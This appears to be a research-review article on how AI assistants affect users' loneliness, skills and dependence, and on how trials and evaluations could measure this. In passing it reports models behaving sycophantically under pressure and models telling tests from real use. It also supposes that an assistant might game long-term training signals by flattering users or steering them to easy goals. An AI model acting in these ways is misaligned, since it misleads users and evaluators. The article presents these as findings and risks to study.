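Some American states now require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use. This might help people who lose track of time, but if Milton and colleagues are right that frequency matters more than session length, it would miss many of the people who feel dependent. The freelancer could open an assistant thirty times a day for two minutes each and never see a warning. A weekly count of how often she opened it might be more useful to her, though she would still have to decide how many times was too many. Someone would also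 need to test whether seeing the count changed what she did, since the warning labels about sycophancy made people only slightly less inclined to use a chatbot again.

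## What changes when people stop using an assistant?

The freelancer has used an assistant for about a year. Before that, she showed drafts of her most difficult emails to a former colleague, and they often ended up talking for half an hour. A trial that gave her a new chatbot for a month would miss the change, because she has already stopped sharing the drafts. If she lost her assistant for two weeks, she might ring the colleague again, write the emails alone or put them off. Any of these would help show what the assistant had replaced.

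In a deactivation experiment, randomly chosen users give up a technology for a time. Researchers have run several on social media. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the one on AI assistants, point out that trials that introduce people to AI can measure only its effects on new users, and that people who don't use AI are getting harder to find. But taking an assistant away isn't the exact reverse of introducing it. For example, the freelancer's colleague may have moved on, and the freelancer may be out of practice at starting such emails herself.

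### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran their experiment in the United States between May and July 2026. The 625 participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. Most of them (84%) used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Any effect on these people's social lives would mostly be a side effect of using AI for something else.

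One group gave up AI for fourteen days and the other for one, so that both groups had to abstain. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Both groups filled in surveys before and during the two weeks, and answered short daily questions about how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working.

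The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | narrowly not |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | yes |
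| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | no, but the gap grew significantly |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | no |

People who went without AI saw more of other people and felt slightly less lonely, but their mood and general wellbeing did not detectably change.

Two weeks after the experiment, when people were free to use AI again, 442 of them answered another survey. The fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. This doesn't show that the effect had grown, because fewer people answered and the researchers calculated the difference differently. The fourteen-day group now also felt more competent and more in control of their choices (0.18 for each), although neither difference had been significant when the fourteen days ended. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such feelings take longer to develop. The freelancer might need a few more weeks of work before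 she noticed that she could manage by herself. But the result for control was at the threshold of significance, so it could easily be chance.

Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while the time they usually spent with AI each day made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that an assistant changes routines slowly, so a trial with new users would miss some of its effects. But people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

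### How far the result can be trusted

At the end of the two weeks, 85.9% of the fourteen-day group completed the survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. A likely reason is that the fourteen-day group was offered an $80 bonus for abstaining, while the one-day group was offered $5.71. Randomly assigned groups stay comparable only if similar people drop out of each. If mostly busy, sociable people left the one-day group, those who remained would make it look lonelier than it was.

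If the one-day group had kept as many people as the other, the extra people would have made up roughly 14% of it. For dropout to explain the whole difference of 0.10, their loneliness would need to have fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed (0.10 / 0.14). That is a large gap, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole result. It could explain some of it, though, and with a *p*-value of 0.028, the effect on loneliness can't shrink much before it stops being significant. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to account for dropout.

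Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and may have expected to feel more connected to others. Because they reported their own loneliness and social contact, that expectation could have affected the results. If they had simply wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have reported a better mood too, but they didn't. The self-reports could still be unreliable. At the follow-up, the fourteen-day group said they were using AI much less than the one-day group did (−0.43), but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no clear difference. The fourteen-day group may have cut back on other assistants, which the records don't cover, or remembered their use as lighter than it was.

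Among participants who finished, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully with the rules. The extension couldn't have detected someone using a different assistant on a phone. Breaking the rules makes the groups more alike, so the effect of giving up AI completely may be slightly larger than the trial's estimate.

OpenAI funded the payments to participants through a research grant. Zhao and colleagues say the company had no part in designing the study or deciding to publish it, and the results are not favorable to its product.

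### Displaced requests or freed attention?

Giving up AI could reduce loneliness in at least two ways. People may ask each other for help instead of asking an assistant, for example with a recipe or ideas for a project, and have a conversation as a result. Or they may spend less time on their devices, which leaves more time and attention for the people around them. Using an assistant could instead reduce loneliness if people spent the time it saves with friends, but then giving up AI should have reduced social contact.

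At the end of the two weeks, the fourteen-day group described in their own words how their social interactions had changed. About 42% of the answers described an improvement, about the same share described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. In 7.7% of the answers, people mentioned turning to others for something they would have sought from AI, in 9.2% they mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and in 8.5% they said they felt more present or genuine in conversation.

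These answers slightly favour freed attention as the explanation, although Zhao and colleagues' discussion concentrates on displaced requests. The difference is too small to show which explanation is right, since people mention only what comes to mind. Displaced requests are unlikely to explain the result alone unless many people made them without mentioning it. If only the 7.7% who mentioned them had become less lonely, that group's loneliness would need to have fallen by an average of 1.3 standard deviations to produce the overall average fall of 0.10.

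The researchers also checked whether changes in people's social lives during the first week accounted for their loneliness at the end. Extra time spent socialising seemed to account for a small part of the fall in loneliness, and greater satisfaction with social interactions for a larger part. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to socialise more. It therefore can't show whether socialising made people less lonely or whether people who felt less lonely for another reason went out more.

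If stopping helps mainly by freeing up attention, the freelancer could get much of the benefit by closing the assistant in the evenings. If it helps mainly because people go back to asking each other for help, she would have to call her former colleague about an email even when the assistant could fix it faster.

### When help disappears after practice

Other researchers let people practise a task with AI, then take it away and compare their unaided work with that of people who practised without AI.

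*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. The experiment covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026). Students practised mathematics without AI, with "GPT Base" (which worked like ordinary ChatGPT), or with "GPT Tutor", which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

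During practice, students' grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When students then worked alone, those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. If the average student without AI scored 50, that would be a score of about 41 or 42. Students who had practised with GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss, but their advantage during practice didn't lead to a similar advantage afterwards.

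Adults lose some performance too, even after using an assistant for only a few minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems without it. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

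| Problems | Solved alone: AI earlier / no AI | Skipped: AI earlier / no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585 people) | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment almost certainly overestimates the loss. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, in order to leave out people who couldn't do fractions, but almost anyone could pass with GPT-5 supplying the answers. The group without AI lost about a quarter of its members and the AI group only 3%, so more of the weakest participants remained in the AI group. Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment, using an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference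 in skipping was no longer significant.

The reading experiment also tested participants at the start and found a bigger gap, so the effect doesn't depend on that flaw. Liu and colleagues think instant answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. People who have every problem solved for them also don't find out what they can do. However, participants' pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, so skipping a fraction problem in a paid survey isn't much like giving up on something that matters to them.

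Paid work that involves learning something new may be closer to the freelancer's life. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 people who regularly programmed in Python had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

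The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with 65% to 67% for the other group, depending on which published figure one uses (*d* = 0.74). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which was probably good practice. The assistant group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

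In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers changed recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to prevent this. The programmers may have used AI out of habit, or just to finish a paid task quickly.

These experiments lasted from about a quarter of an hour to four school sessions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of a commercial mathematics platform, covers nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It has no random assignment, but Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a telling pattern in that study's data. Students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and did worse on later supervised tests of the material but better on unsupervised ones.

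### When the loss shrank or vanished

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings of the programmers who had the assistant and sorted most of them by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find errors or check code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
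| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People in the last three rows did about as well as the average person without an assistant, or better. Those in the last two rows also let the assistant write code, but then made sure they understood it. However, each row has so few people that one keen learner can change its average a lot, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

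Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their improved fractions experiment. People who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. But the 37 people who had access to AI and reported not using it solved 89%. They had practised without help, just like the group that never had AI, so their 12-point lead over that group probably reflects earlier differences between the people, which the easy test at the start hadn't shown. Such differences may also explain some of the poor results among people who asked for answers.

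In one experiment, ordinary ChatGPT helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards. They were also more likely to cheat on that test, which may account for up to a third of the gain. A week later, without AI, they still scored 5.1 points higher than the others (0.27 standard deviations).

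The difference from Bastani and colleagues' result may come from the task. People learn to solve equations by solving them, and an answer from AI replaces that practice, but they can learn about a new subject from a good explanation. ChatGPT users in Contractor and Reyes's experiment spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Those who had ChatGPT do the writing produced much better essays that day (by 0.54 standard deviations), but the advantage was gone a week later. Contractor and Reyes also warn that study time was nearly constant in the laboratory. Students at home often use AI to finish sooner, and may then learn less.

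An assistant can also let the user do the work and comment on it. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised replying to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation. Something similar would suit the freelancer, who could write the difficult email herself and ask the assistant only what the client might misunderstand.

But making people do more of the thinking doesn't always work. In another trial that Fan reviews, 329 students got feedback on their work for a semester. Those who were told what to change were much more likely to revise than those who got only questions to reflect on, and a mixture of the two worked best. Beginners often couldn't use the questions to revise.

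Anthropic, which employs a co-author of the programming study, points to the learning modes in some assistants. These could help people who want to learn, but the freelancer is unlikely to turn one on when a client is waiting.

### Is a lost skill always a loss?

People give up skills all the time. If a freelancer forgets how to lay out an invoice because software does it, the loss is probably worth it, since she could spend the time she saves on work she is better at. Testing her without the software would show only that she has lost a skill she doesn't need.

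How good the trade is depends on what else the skill is for. Liu and colleagues argue that pupils who never master fractions will struggle with algebra, even though fractions may look like a job for a calculator. The programmers' weakness at finding errors matters because somebody has to check the code that AI writes. The freelancer can hand over the email about the delay, but she has to explain the delay herself when the client rings, and writing to clients is practice for talking to them.

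A user can also misjudge the tradeoff of relying on an assistant, because she can tell little from her work with it about how well she would do without it. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored systematically higher with AI than they did later without it.

Fan distinguishes between using a skill people already have and forming a new one. Nearly all of these experiments concern people who were still learning. The freelancer had been writing to clients for years before she got an assistant, so a student's failure to learn equations is weak evidence about whether she will forget how to write an email. Evidence about losing established skills is thinner. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of doctors who perform endoscopies. Its results were consistent with the doctors losing skill after using AI routinely, but the study was observational.

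People may also do worse just after losing an assistant because they haven't adjusted yet, rather than because they have lost skill. Someone who has driven an automatic for a year may stall a manual car on the first morning and drive it normally by the end of the week. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Adjustment is a less convincing explanation for the results of a trial that Fan describes, in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally, which suggests that the chatbot group had learned less in the first place.

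The two-week results on loneliness may also reflect a period of adjustment. The gap in social contact widened daily, so it wasn't just due to the novelty of the first weekend. But after three months without AI, the freelancer might have gone back to search engines and old templates, and stopped ringing her colleague. Zhao and colleagues' participants did say they felt more competent two weeks after getting AI back, but nobody tested whether they had become better at doing anything without it.

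## How could tests and studies detect these effects over time?

A developer can have thousands of an assistant's replies graded in an afternoon. A trial that follows users for three months costs far more, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results come in. Grading replies is therefore worthwhile, as long as nobody treats the grades as evidence about things they can't measure.

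### Grading replies and simulated conversations

In the cheapest test, a person or a language model grades one reply at a time. If a freelancer asks for help with a late project, the grader can check whether the recovery plan leaves time for checking the work and whether the draft message to the client mentions the delay, but not whether she sends the message or how the assistant would respond if she objected to it.

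Researchers test an assistant over a whole conversation by having a language model act as a simulated user. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios for such tests. In one, a user anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating test data. The simulated user sends five messages and adapts them to the assistant's replies. Another language model then judges whether the assistant gave in or flattered the user without good reason and, separately, whether it acknowledged what the user was going through.

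With ordinary instructions, eight current models failed on sycophancy in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the relevant scenarios. Of these failures, 94% came after the assistant's first reply, so a test of single replies would have missed nearly all of them. The team built each scenario twice and favoured versions on which one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had failed, so these rates aren't estimates for everyday use. About two-thirds of the failures were mild enough to fix by changing one clause.

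Scoring warmth separately exposed a side effect that a test for sycophancy alone would have missed. When the researchers told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7%, but its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings or choices rose from 5.5% to 42%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy to 25% with almost no cold replies, though the researchers had tuned these instructions against their own scoring rules.

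*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, with 809 measures of conduct that experts or earlier benchmarks had linked to benefit or harm. For example, helping a student reason towards an answer counts as beneficial, and doing the task without any explanation counts as harmful. The researchers ran 48,540 six-turn conversations between ten models and simulated teenagers and adults. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%.

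A majority of expert reviewers agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they checked, compared with about half expected by chance. The scenarios deliberately put pressure on the model, and the judge scored its conduct rather than anyone's wellbeing, so the results don't show that assistants harm nearly half their users. A measure also depends on who the user is, because doing the whole task may be bad for a student but exactly what a freelancer needs.

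### When simulated users behave like assistants

A test with simulated users is useful only if they react roughly as real users would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated customers are wordier and more polite than real ones and supply more details. A simulated customer may open with her full name, email address and order number, while a real one mentions a return and gives her first name. The paper calls this an "easy mode" for the system under test. The result fits Bean and colleagues' finding that simulated patients got much more out of the same assistants than real people did.

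Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause inside a model. They had it reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and averaged the difference between its activations in the two roles. The resulting steering vector for "acting as the user" pointed away, but only weakly, from most traits of a helpful assistant, such as being accommodating and cooperative. Pushing the model in this direction made its messages shorter and more casual.

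The push did much less to help the model predict when people leave. The team took 735 real conversations that had ended after eight exchanges and had the model predict, after each exchange, whether the user would stop there. It picked the right moment in 4.4% of conversations without any push and in 5.9% with the best setting. A stronger push made it predict more departures, but often far too early. This is a serious weakness for testing dependence, which is largely a matter of when people stop and how soon they come back.

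Simulated users can also push back at the wrong times. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real and simulated users' replies in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulated user based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It objected mainly when the assistant's position was wrong, as judged by another language model. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user corrected the claim it was supposed to hold.

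A sycophancy test with such a user mostly checks whether the assistant accepts a correction. The freelancer is more likely to push back when the assistant is right and she doesn't want to hear it. Two simulators based on Claude reacted to disagreement much as real users did, but pushed back far more often overall. Huang concludes that researchers should check each simulator for the reaction they want to study. Language models did the labelling in this study too, so the exact rates are uncertain.

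Distress is even harder to simulate. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) used seven invented people, each with a detailed personality, who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Each had one conversation with each of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.2. The models talked 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the help-seeker, and all four sometimes offered solutions before exploring the situation. People under acute stress can take in little at once, so crisis workers usually listen first.

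A simulated person's relief is harder to measure than an adviser's word count. In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, GPT-4.1 played all seven help-seekers, and another model judged their stress from what they wrote at the start and end of each conversation. Stress appeared to fall with every adviser, but after correction for multiple tests the drop was significant only when GPT-4.1 was also the adviser. The researchers warn that a simulated person may seem calmer only because the model playing them echoes the adviser's language, and that the result would need confirmation with real people.

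The assistant may also behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A simulated user who writes like an assistant could make a test easier to recognize.

### What conversation logs can show

Studying real conversations avoids the problem of unrealistic users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

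The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The team also searched for signs of actual harm, not only the risk of it. Some users sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". The classifier found actions of this kind in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues believe the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may not return to tell Claude.

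Classification errors could also make the figures too high. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.076%, or about two-thirds. When the team checked the classifier, more than 95% of its ratings were within one step of the human labels on a four-step scale. That is good agreement for finding broad patterns, but it doesn't rule out such rare errors.

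The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risks. But ratings were well below average when a conversation showed that someone had acted and regretted it. People who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly. Ratings can therefore reveal only the harms that users notice.

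A classifier could count how often someone rewords the same worried question, or how many versions of one email they request. But Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so if the freelancer asked whether her message was rude in four different chats, these would look like four ordinary questions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks for several forms of emotional overreliance across people's chat histories with AI companions. Someone who accepts an incorrect diagnosis has clearly relied on the AI too much, but the paper points out that emotional overreliance has no such threshold, because there is no correct amount of comfort.

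Even a complete chat history doesn't show whether the freelancer sent the email, slept badly or asked her sister the same question, so researchers have to study people to find out.

### Following people through their lives

In a panel study, researchers survey the same people repeatedly, perhaps once a month for a year. They can compare a person's months of heavy use with her own months of light use, which rules out lasting differences between people, such as personality, as an explanation. They can also see whether her use or her mood changes first. But an event such as losing a client can still change both at once.

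A monthly survey would also miss relief that fades within hours. Experience sampling, which Zaboski and colleagues propose for studying reassurance, can capture it, but the questions can change behaviour. If the freelancer has to report on her phone every evening whether she has sent the message, that may prompt her to send it.

Alongside these daily measurements, researchers can randomly vary what the assistant does for the same person. For example, each time a user asks for another draft of an email, a coin toss could decide whether the assistant also tells her that the current draft is ready to send. The researchers then record whether she sends it within the hour. If 200 users each ask for 30 drafts, the study has 6,000 coin tosses, and researchers can compare what each user does with and without the message.

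This design, often called a micro-randomised trial, works well for quick effects. Slow effects can carry over from one condition to the other. If the freelancer reads on Monday that her draft is good enough, she may be more relaxed about Tuesday's draft, whichever condition Tuesday is assigned. Loneliness also changes too slowly to rise and fall with the assistant's agreeableness each day. Longer blocks help a little. The freelancer could run a rough test herself by tossing a coin each Monday to decide whether to use the assistant for client emails that week, and noting how long she takes to send each one.

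To measure effects that build up over months, researchers have to assign each person to one group and keep them there. Academic teams do this in a randomised trial. Developers can do something similar when they release a new feature, by withholding it from a small random share of users, called a held-out group, for several months. Comparing people who switch the feature on early with those who wait is not a good substitute, because the two groups differ anyway. A held-out group lets developers study a very large number of people without asking anyone to change their routine or visit a laboratory. But the company decides what to measure and whether to publish, and its records usually cover messages, ratings and cancelled subscriptions, not whether users kept their promises or how they slept.

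### What should the comparison group do?

A trial's result depends heavily on what the other group does instead.

| Comparison group | What a difference would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | the effect of having an assistant at all | people know which group they are in |
| A neutral version of the assistant | the effect of one kind of conduct, such as agreeing | both versions could be better or worse than none |
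| An active control, such as talking to the assistant about hobbies | whether the advice adds anything to the time and attention | the activity may have benefits of its own |

The deactivation experiment is closest to the first design, the three-week trial of an agreeable assistant used the second, and the UK advice trial used the third. An employer deciding whether to give staff an assistant needs evidence from the first design, while a developer deciding how the assistant should behave needs evidence from the second.

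It isn't obvious what "neutral" means for avoidance. An assistant that politely supplies a seventh draft without comment neither encourages the freelancer to delay nor discourages her. Researchers could instead test several strengths of the same behaviour, as Kirk and colleagues did with friendliness. If people delay more with each increase in strength, the choice of a neutral point matters less.

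When a study compares people with and without an assistant, those without one do different things instead. One may call a friend, another may search the web, and a third may leave an email unwritten. The comparison is still fair, but its result depends on this mix of alternatives, which could differ in another country or ten years from now. Researchers should therefore record what the people without an assistant did.

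### How many people does a trial need?

Small effects require large trials. If a trial has *n* people in each group, chance alone typically moves the gap between the two averages by about √(2/*n*) standard deviations. This is the standard error. Under the usual 5% rule, the gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. Researchers commonly want an 80% probability of detecting a real effect, and for that the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total:

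*d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 15.7/*d*²

| Situation | People per group at the end | Recruits per group if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.2 | 393 | 492 |
| *d* = 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,963 |
| *d* = 0.1, with a good baseline measure | 801 | 1,002 |

A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Several effects in this field are around 0.1 standard deviations, and a trial with 200 people per group would miss a true difference of that size about five times in six.

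The last row shows an easy way to reduce the sample size needed. Suppose people's scores at the start correlate 0.7 with their scores at the end. The starting scores then predict 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the end scores. If the researchers adjust for the starting scores, only the remaining 51% counts as noise, so the required sample falls from 1,570 to about 801.

These figures also explain the appeal of staged releases. If a developer has a million users and holds a feature back from 50,000 of them, it can detect a difference of about 0.013 standard deviations, which is too small for any one person to notice. But if it has to ask people how they feel and only 2% of each group answer, it has responses from just 1,000 held-out users and 19,000 others, and the smallest difference it can reliably detect rises to about 0.09. People who answer such surveys may also differ from those who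 don't.

### A twelve-week trial

No published trial appears to have tested whether a general-purpose assistant makes avoidance, overcommitment or perfectionism worse. Such a trial could work as follows.

The researchers recruit adults who already use an assistant several times a week for plans, drafts or advice. For the first two weeks, everyone uses an ordinary assistant through the trial's own app, and the researchers record how people behave at the start. Chance then divides the participants into two main groups for twelve weeks. One group keeps the ordinary assistant. The other gets the same model with extra instructions:

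- ask when the user will take the next step;
- ask how many hours the user has before writing a plan;
- say when a draft is ready to send;
- answer a request for reassurance once, and point out gently when the same worry returns.

Nobody gets an assistant that the researchers have deliberately made worse, which would be hard to justify for twelve weeks.

The trial should also include a group that goes without an assistant, but many people can't do that for twelve weeks, especially at work. If everyone had to accept the chance of being put in that group, the trial would lose the people who rely on assistants most. The researchers could instead ask in advance who would be willing to go without one, and randomly assign only those people to one of all three groups. They would then compare the group without an assistant only with people in the other two groups who had also said they were willing.

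The main outcomes should be things people do:

| Problem | Outcome | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | days until the person does a feared act | the person names the act at the start, with a clear sign of completion, such as a sent email |
| Avoidance | requests for reassurance each week | counts from the app, plus a daily question about asking friends, relatives, search engines and other assistants |
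| Overcommitment | commitments made and commitments kept | a weekly list of promises with dates, which the person checks when each date arrives |
| Overcommitment | hours worked, including evenings and weekends | a short daily entry |
| Perfectionism | revisions after a draft was good enough | saved drafts, which independent raters judge later |

The average time people take to act can be misleading when some never act. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group do the thing they dread, after an average of 10 days, and 80 of 100 in another group do it, after an average of 14. The first group looks faster only because the average leaves out the 40 people who never acted. Researchers should instead compare how many people in each group have acted by each day. They should also let people cross an act off the list if they give a reason, because a freelancer, for example, may sensibly decide that a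 call is no longer necessary.

Studies of overcommitment have to report the share of promises people keep alongside the number they keep and the hours they spend keeping them. Someone who keeps seven of ten promises has a worse record than someone who keeps six of six, but she has also done more.

People similar to those who would receive the text should judge when a draft is good enough, because a perfectionist writer may never be satisfied. These raters would read the drafts in random order, without knowing which assistant the writer used, and mark each one they would have been content to receive. The researchers would then count the revisions made after the first acceptable draft. A few of these revisions will still be worth making, so the difference between groups is more informative than the count itself.

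The researchers would also measure anxiety, loneliness and life satisfaction at the start, after six weeks and after twelve weeks. An assistant that gets people to send more emails but leaves them more anxious may not have benefited them.

With one main outcome for each problem, a strict correction for three tests increases the required sample by about a third. If each behaviour at the start correlates about 0.5 with the same behaviour later, adjusting for the starting measurement reduces the sample by a quarter. The two changes cancel out, so the trial would again need about 1,963 recruits in each main group to detect a difference of 0.1. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and a small pilot should check it first.

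In the thirteenth week, a random half of each main group would lose access to all assistants, while the daily questions continued. If people who had the ordinary assistant coped worse than those who had the modified one, that would be evidence of greater dependence. If the gap closed within the week, it would suggest that people were adjusting; if it remained, it would suggest that they had lost practice. Only half should stop, because a week off could itself change people's habits, and researchers need a comparison group to separate the later effects of the break from those of the assistant.

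Everyone would answer the same questions again three months later, when they were free to use whatever they liked. The researchers could then see whether any difference had lasted and which kind of assistant people had gone back to.

### Expectations, dropout and moving targets

People who believe that AI is bad for them may feel better without it for that reason alone, and the group without an assistant will always know that it has none. Researchers can tell the two main groups only that the trial compares two versions of an assistant. They should ask everyone at the start what they expect, and at the end which version they think they had. If most people guess correctly, self-reported results deserve less trust. Expectations are less likely to affect time-stamped emails, though someone eager to please could still send one early.

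Dropout can bias the results if some kinds of people are more likely to leave, and recruiting extra people doesn't fix this. For example, the people who avoid acting the most might abandon the modified assistant because it keeps asking them when they'll act. The researchers should follow everyone they assigned, including people who have stopped using the app, and pay participants separately for the final survey. They can then check how unusual the people still missing would have to be to change the conclusion.

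Ideally, the model would stay the same for all twelve weeks. Researchers can ensure this by running an open model themselves, but it may be weaker than the assistants people normally use. The developer of a commercial model may change it halfway through. If both groups get the update on the same day, the comparison between them remains fair, although the result describes a mixture of two models. Comparing everyone's behaviour before and after the update would be much riskier, since the date might coincide with a holiday or a news story about AI. The researchers should log which version produced each reply.

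The model tested in such a trial will probably be out of date by the time the results are published. Repeating a smaller trial with each major model, using the same outcomes, would show whether the effects persist. A developer could do this more cheaply by maintaining a permanent held-out group of users, if an outside team chose the outcomes in advance and had the right to publish the results.

A record of what people dread, promise and keep rewriting is also very private. The app could count reassurance requests on the participant's own device and send researchers only the totals. Participants could choose separately whether to share drafts, and could remove passages before sharing them. A freelancer can consent for herself but not for a client whose angry email may be in the conversation. Researchers also need a plan for when someone mentions suicide. For staged releases, users' permission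 to improve a product is not adequate consent to research on their loneliness.

### Could long-term outcomes guide training?

Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants partly on how people fare in the long run, not only on how satisfied they are at the time. They also tested whether a normal reward model already discourages replies that take over the user's judgement. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite such replies. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did not much change how often these replies appeared. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that this reward model offered little protection.

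Long-term outcomes are difficult to use in place of ratings. A user can rate a single reply within seconds, but a three-month trial with 4,000 people produces only one result per person, and each result depends on hundreds of replies and everything else in that person's life. If a freelancer keeps more of her promises in December, nobody can tell which reply in October helped.

An assistant could also learn to improve the score without helping users. If training rewarded kept promises, the assistant might steer people towards trivially easy ones. If training rewarded favourable survey answers, it might flatter users just before the survey. Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to train on their sycophancy test for a similar reason, since a model would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of ten rules.

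It is more practical to use long-term results to choose between a few finished versions of an assistant. Those versions would not have been trained on the trial's results, so they could not have learned to exploit them. Developers could also train on early signs that predict the later outcome, such as whether a user sends a message within a day of drafting it. They would then need a new trial to check that the sign still predicted the outcome, because an assistant trained to increase prompt sending might get the freelancer to send every message promptly, even an angry one she should have left until morning.
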